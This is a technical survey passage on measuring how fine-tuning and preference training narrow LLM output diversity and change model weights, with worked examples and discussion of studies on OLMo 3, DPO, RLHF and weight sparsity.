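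Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, reached a similar conclusion on sentences that had to include given words, such as "dog" and "park". They tested how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. On sets generated by GPT-4 Turbo, an embedding-based Vendi score agreed 81% of the time and a word-overlap score 48%, compared with 50% for guessing. On another task, explaining why a statement is absurd, both measures agreed with GPT-4o about 77% of the time. GPT-4o matched human choices in 81% of cases, and the five human annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

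People are also an imperfect standard for judging diversity. Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that people rate a set of responses as less diverse when its quality is low, and that they struggle with more than ten at a time. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), annotators agreed less about the variety of genre, tone and style than about quality.

A measure's reliability also depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), the correlation with human majority votes ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 for embedding distance, and from 0.06 to 0.73 for a measure based on how well a set of responses compresses. Measures are more reliable for comparing averages than for judging individual outputs. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found that an LLM judge, embeddings and n-grams agreed moderately when comparing generation methods, but less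 on individual outputs.

Embedding-based scores are thus the best default for content, with distinct-n alongside to show changes in wording. Having people check a few dozen pairs of sets on the actual task is still worthwhile, because maths solutions, for example, can differ in every sentence and use the same method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether two correct solutions took the same approach and agreed on 80% of 80 pairs of solutions, so people can judge this fairly consistently.

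### Diversity within a prompt and across prompts

A model may vary its answers to one question, or give different answers to different questions, and fine-tuning can change either kind of variety without changing the other. For example, a hypothetical chatbot could answer each of 100 prompts differently but repeat the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so its answers vary only between prompts. Another could pick evenly among "Yes", "OK", "Me too" and "I don't know" each time it answers, so its answers vary but don't depend on the prompt.

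| Chatbot | Effective number within a prompt | Effective number over all responses |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer per prompt | 1 | 100 |
| The same four answers every time | 4 | 4 |

The chatbot with four stock answers looks more varied when someone asks it one question repeatedly, but much less varied when someone asks it many questions. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) makes the same point, that high diversity for each prompt doesn't guarantee diversity across a whole test set.

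*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) splits the total into these two sources. It writes the Vendi score of all responses as the variety that remains once the prompt is known, multiplied by the variety that the prompts cause. For the chatbots, the products are 1 × 100 and 4 × 1. The method groups similar prompts, so it works with one response per prompt, but it can need a very large sample. Anyone who can run both models should draw several responses to each prompt, compute the within-prompt score for each, and average. The across-prompt score is a single score computed over one response per prompt. It is meaningful only for comparing models on the same prompts, since a broader set of prompts would raise it for any model.

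### Length, sample size and temperature

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because common words repeat. If a model drew words evenly from a vocabulary of 1,000, the share of different words would be 0.95 in 100 words, 0.63 in 1,000 and 0.20 in 5,000. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this with expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words by the number that even draws would produce:

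expected number = V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)

where V is the vocabulary size and C the total number of words. The model in the example would score 1 at any length.

Real models don't draw words evenly, so EAD can still vary with text length. A model that used only 100 of the 1,000 words would have an EAD of 0.67 on a 100-word text and 0.16 on a 1,000-word text. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed steady with length on film subtitles but fell on Twitter posts. The correction also has little effect when the vocabulary is large. With 100,000 possible tokens, 16 responses of 256 tokens would be expected to contain 4,013 distinct tokens out of 4,096, so the correction changes the score by only 2%. Comparing equal amounts of text from each model is safer.

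Too few samples can hide a loss of diversity. Suppose a base model chooses evenly among 50 story plots and its fine-tuned version chooses evenly among 20. Sixteen stories from each would contain about 13.8 and 11.2 different plots on average, which looks like a loss of a fifth. A hundred stories from each would contain about 43 and 20, close to the true loss of three fifths. The Vendi score has the same problem, since it can't exceed the number of responses. Collision probability and mean embedding distance avoid it because their average over pairs of responses has the same expected value at any sample size.

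Raising the temperature can restore some of the lost diversity. At a temperature of 3, the tuned model in the film example would choose its three words with probabilities of 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20, almost exactly those of the base model at a temperature of 1. In a full response, such a high temperature would also make errors more likely at every token. A fair test of whether users can recover the lost variety therefore compares the two models' diversity at equal quality, which requires measuring both diversity and quality at several temperatures.

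### Wrong answers removed and right answers narrowed

Base models produce more nonsense than tuned models, and most diversity measures count nonsense as variety. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala shuffled the words in each sentence, the diversity score based on word overlap rose from 80 to 97 out of 100. The score based on embedding distance barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28, but it rose to 0.42 for grammatical sentences that made no sense. A fall in measured diversity after fine-tuning may therefore be an improvement.

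Where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects by computing mean embedding distance twice, once over all responses and once over the correct ones. Suppose a base model solves a maths problem half the time, using algebra and a diagram equally often, and its wrong answers are all different. The tuned model is always right but uses algebra 90% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance be 0 between two correct solutions with the same method and 1 for any other pair:

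| Model | All responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Always right, methods still even | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tuned | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The total loss of diversity is 0.695. Removing wrong answers accounts for 0.375 of it (54%). The remaining 0.32 (46%) comes from a narrower range of correct solutions, which is the part that matters to someone who wants several independent ways to solve the problem.

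This method needs at least two correct responses from each model to the same prompt. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least two correct ones less than a fifth of the time, so the comparison mostly covers easier problems. Both averages should use the same prompts, or the two models' scores will reflect different problems. For stories and advice, a human or LLM judge can set a minimum quality instead, but the split depends on where the judge sets that minimum.

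### Choosing what to compare with

The base model is the right reference for measuring what training changed, but it doesn't show how varied the outputs should be. A question with one right answer needs no variety of content, while a request to roll a die should produce each of the six numbers with equal probability. For opinions and creative work, the best available reference is often a collection of human answers.

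Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the target distribution. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than the target, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. Suppose people complete "The film was" with "good" 70% of the time, "long" 20% and "dreadful" 10%, which gives a collision probability of 0.54. The base model's ratio is then 0.70 and the tuned model's is 1.23. Tuning reduced the model's variety, but the base model was more varied than people are, and the tuned model ended up slightly closer to their level of variety. On programming problems, the four assistant models that Skobelev and colleagues tested had median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 before further training on human solutions.

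A model can have a ratio of 1 and still answer differently from people. One that said "dreadful" 70% of the time and "good" 10% would also score 1, though its TV from the human answers would be 0.6. Any report of the ratio should therefore include the distance from the human distribution.

Human answers usually come from many people who each answered once, so much of their variety comes from differences between people. A model that answered consistently, as one person might, would look collapsed by comparison. Such consistency is a fault in a model meant to simulate a survey, but users may want it from an assistant that gives advice.

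## What studies of lost diversity have found

Post-training usually makes a model's responses to a prompt more alike, but studies differ on how much variety is lost and at which stage. The results so far suggest that the loss depends a lot on how varied the training data were.

### Early evidence from RLHF

In 2022, a writer known as janus suggested that RLHF pulls a model towards a few kinds of text, even when the prompts differ. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first careful tests in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and summaries, then with RLHF using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and scored them with expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), embedding distance and the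 contradiction score.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and embeddings, but the contradiction score did not differ meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but only slightly. To test whether the reward model caused this similarity across posts, Kirk and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. These picks were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the similarity.

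The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed from the base model. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models trained to follow instructions. They suspect their measures work poorly on long responses. Another possible reason is that this SFT model was trained on responses from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so its outputs may have varied little even before RLHF. The summarisation model, by contrast, was trained on summaries by many people.

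A later study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured how each training stage affected the variety of next-token predictions and, separately, the variety of finished outputs. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so researchers reporting a change in diversity need to specify which kind they measured.

### Three training routes from one base model

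The most detailed stage-by-stage evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, whose 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints include a base model and three lines of models trained from it:

- **Think** learned to reason before answering. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, again followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
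- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, maths, instructions, stories and contested opinions. Karouzos and colleagues removed any reasoning and measured the embedding distance between the 16 final answers to each prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks:

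| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and very little afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO, so the two lines ended up with almost the same diversity.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised that to 62%. This is good evidence that SFT can widen a model's outputs, but it doesn't show what the Instruct data would have done to the base model, so it can't establish that broader SFT data reduce diversity less. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of sources, since the Instruct data contain no reasoning.

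Diversity recovered from 34% to 92% of the base model's level on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but fell from 48% to 39% on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests.

Instruct's larger loss of diversity during DPO is also hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose before DPO began. That is plausible, but the two lines also used different preference data, and each was trained only once.

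RL-Zero's 93% may understate how much diversity reinforcement learning removes, because most of these models had learned little, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its diversity. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

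One RL-Zero version did improve a lot on one task, HumanEval, where its accuracy rose from 1.6% to 66.5% and its overall diversity rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. But embedding distance among correct solutions fell from 0.12 to 0.07. The base model had few correct solutions to compare, so this is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning made correct solutions less diverse.

### Varied words, similar answers

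On many open-ended tasks, the tuned models gave more similar answers in more varied wording. For stories, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone measuring only distinct words would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

Some of the rise in EAD may come from the base model getting stuck in loops. The experiment allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and a looping model repeats the same word sequences many times, which lowers its EAD. On GSM8K, EAD fell instead, as did embedding distance. For Think, EAD dropped from 0.45 to 0.32.

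By the contradiction score, Think's responses on contested topics still contradicted one another slightly more often than they implied one another, even though their embeddings had moved much closer together. Incoherence can also produce such a score.

The stories got better as they became more alike. A judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. That helps someone who wants one good story, but the loss of variety is a drawback for anyone who wants twenty different ones.

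### Does the reasoning cause the narrowing?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering reduces the diversity of the Think models' outputs, since it might lead a model to settle on one answer each time. They inserted an empty block of reasoning, which made the models answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the loss lies in the weights.

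Their own results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. When the final Think model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, its embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The distance also rose from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles and from 0.09 to 0.17 on another. But the summaries got worse. On the first set of news articles, a judge preferred 98% of the model's summaries to a reference summary with reasoning, and only 50% without it. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore be a wider range of mistakes.

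### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues applied the split described in the previous section to six tasks with checkable answers. They report that narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval.

The scores listed for the final models give larger shares than the published percentages on some tasks. For Think on GSM8K, the distance fell by 0.121 over all responses (from 0.172 to 0.051) and by 0.085 over correct responses (from 0.135 to 0.050), so the share is 0.085/0.121, or 70%. The same calculation gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The published percentages may average over more checkpoints. The exact shares are uncertain, but removing errors explains most of the loss on HumanEval and much less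 of it on maths and IFEval.

When a model's correct solutions are less varied, sampling several answers and taking the most common one improves accuracy less. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

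### A narrow default can hide a lost ability

All these studies sampled responses to ordinary prompts. A model that always gives one view in response to such prompts may still be able to give others on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish default collapse, in which one perspective dominates when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one, from steerability loss, in which the model stops following instructions to take a different perspective.

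The study used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, it trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, making 12 training runs per model. It used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. The test set contained all questions about work and family and a third of the rest, none of which were used in training.

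At each checkpoint, they tested the model in three ways:

1. **Default:** which answer does the model choose when the prompt mentions no perspective?
2. **Steering:** when told to answer from one side, does it choose that side's answer? A question counts as a success only if the model can follow instructions for both sides.
3. **Recognition:** when given a description of one side, can the model identify the matching answer? Again, it has to succeed for both sides.

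Early in the first pass through the data, models trained with SFT were already choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions. They more gradually became less able to follow instructions to take the other side, and eventually gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. DPO and RLHF had similar effects. The changes carried over to questions about work and family, and to answers written in the models' own words, although there the models kept the ability to argue the other side longer.

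Most steering failures came with recognition failures, so refusing to express the other view explained only a small share of them. To test the connection, Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama models, whose steering and recognition scores were both near zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The ability was therefore easy to restore, but some of the improvement in steering may come from practice on a closely related task, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

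These experiments deliberately trained on one side of one value, which ordinary post-training doesn't do. They show that strong one-sided training can remove an ability, but not that commercial models have lost it to the same degree. They also suggest that any diversity study would benefit from explicitly asking the tuned model for the answers that have disappeared from its ordinary responses.

### SFT can move diversity in either direction

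Instruct's partial recovery suggests that SFT doesn't always narrow outputs. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by training four small assistant models from the Gemma and Qwen families on human answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt paired a description of a demographic group with a survey question. They divided the collision probability of the model's answers by that of answers from people in the same group, so a ratio above 1 again means that the model's answers are less varied than the people's.

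Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so their effective number of answers was between a third and two thirds of people's. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had ratios within 10% of 1.

Training on a small amount of data could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to that level, but early in training its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22. The ratio recovered as the training set grew.

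Training on too little data can narrow a model's outputs. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, which gives a collision probability of 0.5. A model trained on one small sample of their answers might learn a 70–30 split, and a model trained on another might learn 30–70. The errors cancel on average, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58, so its answers are less varied than people's.

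A model's outputs can also be too diverse. If people split 90–10 between two options and the model has so far learned only to guess evenly, its collision probability is 0.5, while theirs is 0.82. Skobelev and colleagues found both too little and too much diversity when they trained thousands of small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew.

The researchers also trained the four assistant models on human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the programs were in structure. Before this training, the two Qwen models' programs varied more than people's, and the two Gemma models' programs varied less. All four models moved closer to the human level.

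Given enough examples, SFT therefore tends to move a model towards the diversity of its training data. Think's 62% loss is consistent with this, because data written by two models may be much less varied than the base model's outputs. The study's title, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, is true of fine-tuning on enough data with the desired variety, but chat training data often lack that variety.

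### How preference tuning can amplify a majority

Preference tuning can make a model almost always give the response that only a modest majority of people prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this from the first section's formula for the ideal tuned model, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β).

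Reward models usually assume that the share of people who prefer response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 80% prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1, and the reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39. Putting this gap into the formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(1.39/β), which equals 4 to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the tuned model chooses A this often:

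| Share of people preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues write that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the 80% majority multiplies the odds by about a million. Even if the starting model gave A only a 1% chance, the ideal tuned model would choose it 99.99% of the time. The same calculation applies to style. If 55% of annotators slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the tuned model will use it 88% of the time.

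Annotators may also prefer familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that people favour responses to which the base model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In the film example, suppose the reward is 0.1 times the logarithm of a word's starting probability, and β is 0.1. The ideal tuned model then squares the starting probabilities and rescales them, so 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The outputs become less varied even though nobody prefers any of the words for its meaning.

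Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse. Both rely on the same formula. The proof shows that any response with a nonzero starting probability keeps a nonzero probability. The 20% minority's answer above does too, but its probability is about one in a million, so users would practically never see it. With no penalty, the ideal model would never choose it. The penalty therefore reduces the loss of diversity, but at the usual values of β it is too weak to preserve much of the minority's share.

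The KL penalty rewards the tuned model both for keeping its outputs spread out and for choosing responses that are likely under the starting model. The more useful part of Slocum and colleagues' criticism is that a single weight controls both. Their method weights the two separately, so a developer can increase variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point.

One study used Mistral 7B Instruct to test a training method with an adjustable weight on variety. Both of the paper's example stories about a doctor from the DPO-trained model feature a "Dr. Amelia". Doubling the relative weight on variety produced more varied stories with far fewer garbled words than raising the temperature to 1.4 did. A still higher weight, which in theory would match the population's preferences, reduced quality. Some disagreement among annotators is error, and amplifying the majority helps remove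 it.

### Reinforcement learning when several answers are right

When a program marks answers right or wrong, every correct answer gets the same reward and there is no majority to amplify. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same formula then leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged.

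For example, suppose the starting model solves a problem with algebra 45% of the time and with a diagram 5% of the time, and is wrong the other half. If β is small, the ideal tuned model is almost always right, and it uses algebra 90% of the time and a diagram 10%. Lowering β further removes more errors but never makes the diagram more common relative to algebra.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly trained model can produce little variety, because the distribution that best satisfies the objective can be narrow. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't reliably help. Their remedy is to give rare correct answers a higher reward. In this example, the two methods would become equally common if the reward for the diagram were higher by β × ln 9, which is 0.22 when β is 0.1.

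This argument explains why a rare method stays rare, but not why correct answers would become less varied than in the starting model, since the ratio is still 9 to 1.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason that the ratio might change during training without a KL penalty. The model samples common answers more often, so they receive more of the updates. In an idealised version of training, with one adjustable score per answer, the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

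p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both correct answers. The rate is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, which favours the answer that is already more common. When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities has grown from 1.7 to about 3.7.

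If every answer earns the same reward, a is zero for all of them and this equation predicts no change, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards is too strong. The effect occurs only when some answers earn less than others, and it slows down as those answers disappear. Real networks also share weights between answers, which the idealised version ignores.

The proposed correction divides each reward by how often the answer appears in the current batch. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, standard reinforcement learning settled on one region, while the corrected version covered all four.

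### Comparing the explanations with the results

The largest loss of diversity in the OLMo 3 study happened during Think's SFT, which uses no rewards, preferences or KL penalty, so the theories about preference tuning and reinforcement learning can't explain it. Narrow training data can explain it, and Skobelev and colleagues' results and Instruct's recovery during its second round of SFT both support this explanation. None of these studies tested it directly, which would mean training copies of one base model on the same prompts, with responses from one source, two sources or many, and measuring each copy's diversity.

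Majority amplification could plausibly explain much of the 23-point drop in Instruct's diversity at DPO. It doesn't explain the results on every task, because DPO raised Instruct's diversity on GSM8K by 21 points.

The formula also predicts that a stronger KL penalty preserves more diversity, and the evidence on this conflicts. Dierking and colleagues found, as predicted, that a weaker penalty made the trained view more dominant and the models harder to steer. But when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries became worse and less varied. One possible reason is that Dierking and colleagues' RLHF had only two answers per question, so they could compute the reward and penalty exactly. Kirk and colleagues had to estimate both from sampled summaries, so their training may have ended further from the ideal model that the formula describes.

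Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has mixed effects on diversity. The OLMo 3 models went through it without a KL penalty, so Sinha and colleagues' mechanism could have operated freely. Yet diversity rose slightly in the Think line, fell slightly in the Instruct line, and mostly survived in RL-Zero, which is a weak test because its abilities changed little. Narrowing would produce a frequent pattern described by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in which this kind of training makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts does.

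Reinforcement learning can also increase variety if the reward favors it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding responses that differed from one another and met a quality threshold. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. Its prompts assigned it different numbered roles, such as "You are role 3". The result shows that the model learned to give different answers in different roles, but not that its answers to one fixed prompt became more varied.

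## Measuring change in the weights and activations

Classifiers, KL estimates and diversity scores all work on text. Anyone who has both models' weights can also compare the networks directly, either weight by weight or by the activations their layers produce on the same text. Comparing weights takes little compute because it needs no prompts or sampling. But weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on the outputs, from none to ruining the model.

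### Three measures of a weight change

A network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. Subtracting a base model's matrix from the tuned model's gives the update, which researchers usually summarise in one of three ways:

- The relative norm is the size of the update divided by the size of the base matrix. The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
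- The share of weights changed is the fraction of entries that differ, or that differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
- The rank is the number of independent patterns in the update. If every row is a multiple of one row, the rank is 1.

Suppose a base matrix has the rows (1, 5) and (5, 7), so its size is √(1 + 25 + 25 + 49), or 10. Three updates of equal size look quite different by the other two measures:

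| Rows of the update | Relative norm | Weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) | 2% | 100% | 1 |
| (0.2, 0) and (0, 0) | 2% | 25% | 1 |
| (0.14, 0) and (0, 0.14) | 2% | 50% | 2 |

All three measures need downloadable weights for both models, and the models must have the same architecture. The fine-tuned model must also have been trained from that base model. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B wasn't trained from the main release of its base model. The SFT weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release and 0.995 with a checkpoint from late in pretraining. On one rank measure, the difference between the SFT model and the main release looked just like a fine-tuning update, so it helps to check the cosine similarity first.

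Across seven pairs of base and chat models, Altaf measured relative norms of 1% to 13%. In OLMo 2 1B, SFT changed the weights by 9.8%, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT.

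They suspected that the training data mattered more than the method, since reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own responses and SFT usually doesn't. To separate the two, they looked for SFT on familiar data and DPO on unfamiliar data:

| Training | Data close to the model's own outputs? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Yes | 91.2% |
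| The same, repeated in rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |
| DPO without that earlier SFT | No | 7.7% |

So SFT can leave most weights unchanged, and DPO can change nearly all of them, which is good evidence against a fixed difference between the methods. It is weaker evidence that the data are the cause, because the models come from different training recipes and other settings may have differed.

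Fine-tuning also tends to change the same weights from run to run. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Which weights change therefore depends partly on the starting model, so knowing which ones changed may reveal little about what the model learned.

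### How rounding hides small changes

Many released models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a format with only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values is between 1/256 and 1/128 of a weight's size. For a weight near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding erases any shift smaller than half that, about 0.00006.

According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a typical learning rate in reinforcement learning, which scales each training step, is about 0.000003. If each step moves a weight by roughly that amount, a weight near 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. A weight near 0.001 needs only two, because the gap between adjacent storable values is much smaller there.

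Small steps can add up like this only if the training software keeps a copy of the weights in higher precision than bf16. Otherwise, each small step is rounded away before the next one is added. Altaf made the mistake of keeping only bf16 weights in a first round of fine-tuning, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

Several results suggest that much of the sparsity comes from rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that the sparsity is weak in 32-bit numbers, strong in ordinary 16-bit numbers, stronger in bf16 and strongest in 8-bit numbers. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Both results count against Mukherjee and colleagues' view that training never touches about 70% of the weights. More likely, training produces updates for most of these weights, but the updates are too small to change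 the stored values.

A fixed tolerance introduces errors because a weight near 0.000001 could double and still count as unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001. For one Mistral model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, the share of weights counted as changed was 11% at that tolerance and 41% at one a thousand times smaller. For DeepSeek's maths model, the share stayed at about 32%.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this by checking whether the two stored bf16 values were identical. By this test, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. The contrast is still large, though the earlier figures for reinforcement learning were mostly higher. In two Qwen3-14B models from Huan and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, SFT left 18.8% of weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.3%. SFT also produced the larger KL divergence from the base model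 in that experiment.

### A threshold that no weight crossed

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) rejects the idea that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork. Verma counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By this measure, no weights changed in a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on all its weights. The same was true of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

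This doesn't contradict the earlier counts, because the thresholds are so different. If a matrix's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's threshold is 0.0002, which is 20 times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. A weight that moved by 0.0001 would count as changed under their rule but not under Verma's.

Verma concludes that training shifts all the weights slightly instead of changing a distinct group. But finding no weights that cross the threshold doesn't show this, because the count would also be zero if training had moved a fifth of the weights by 0.0001 and left the rest unchanged.

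The book gives the full fine-tune's relative norm as 0.00101%, which is probably a misprint for 0.101%. The same table lists 0.00106 and 0.00114, without percent signs, for the two main kinds of layer, and the total can't be a hundred times smaller than its largest parts. A value near 0.1% is also closer to the changes of just under 0.5% in OLMo 2's later stages. The LoRA run moved the weights about a seventh as far, but it used a larger model and half as many steps, so the gap isn't due to LoRA alone.

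### Comparing rank with noise

The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had ranks above 99% of the maximum. A matrix of random numbers also has nearly full rank, so high rank alone doesn't show that training altered the matrices in almost every possible way. Altaf therefore compared each update with random noise of the same shape.

A matrix's rank depends on how one measures it. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-1 patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. One measure counts the patterns at least 1% as strong as the strongest. Another, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength. For a matrix with one pattern of strength 10 and 99 patterns of strength 1, the count is 100, but the stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2.

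The table gives both measures for updates to Qwen2.5-0.5B, as percentages of the maximum rank:

| Update | Count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% |
| SFT on instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| Training on Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| Training on Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% |
| Training on text with its words shuffled | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| DPO with a random half of the preferences reversed | 96.7% | 5.5% |

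The SFT update looks almost like noise by the count, but it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong patterns and many weak ones.

Neither measure shows what the model learned. Training on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave nearly the same values. The two DPO runs also gave nearly the same values, although the normal run preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the run with reversed preferences scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

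### Why weights and outputs can change by different amounts

Besides the neuron swaps mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues describe two changes to the weights that leave the outputs identical. Both are in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. One reorders the parallel units called heads. The other rotates the numbers that one matrix produces and undoes the rotation in the next. In the simplest case, a network with just two weights multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4. Changing the weights to 6 and 2 still gives 12 times the input.

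Such symmetries matter most when comparing networks trained separately. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and usually stays fairly close to them, so it is unlikely to have swapped its neurons. A more serious problem for fine-tuning is that the outputs are much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. For small changes, Zhu and colleagues use the approximation

KL ≈ ½ Σ F(i, j) × Δ(i) × Δ(j), summed over all pairs of weights i and j

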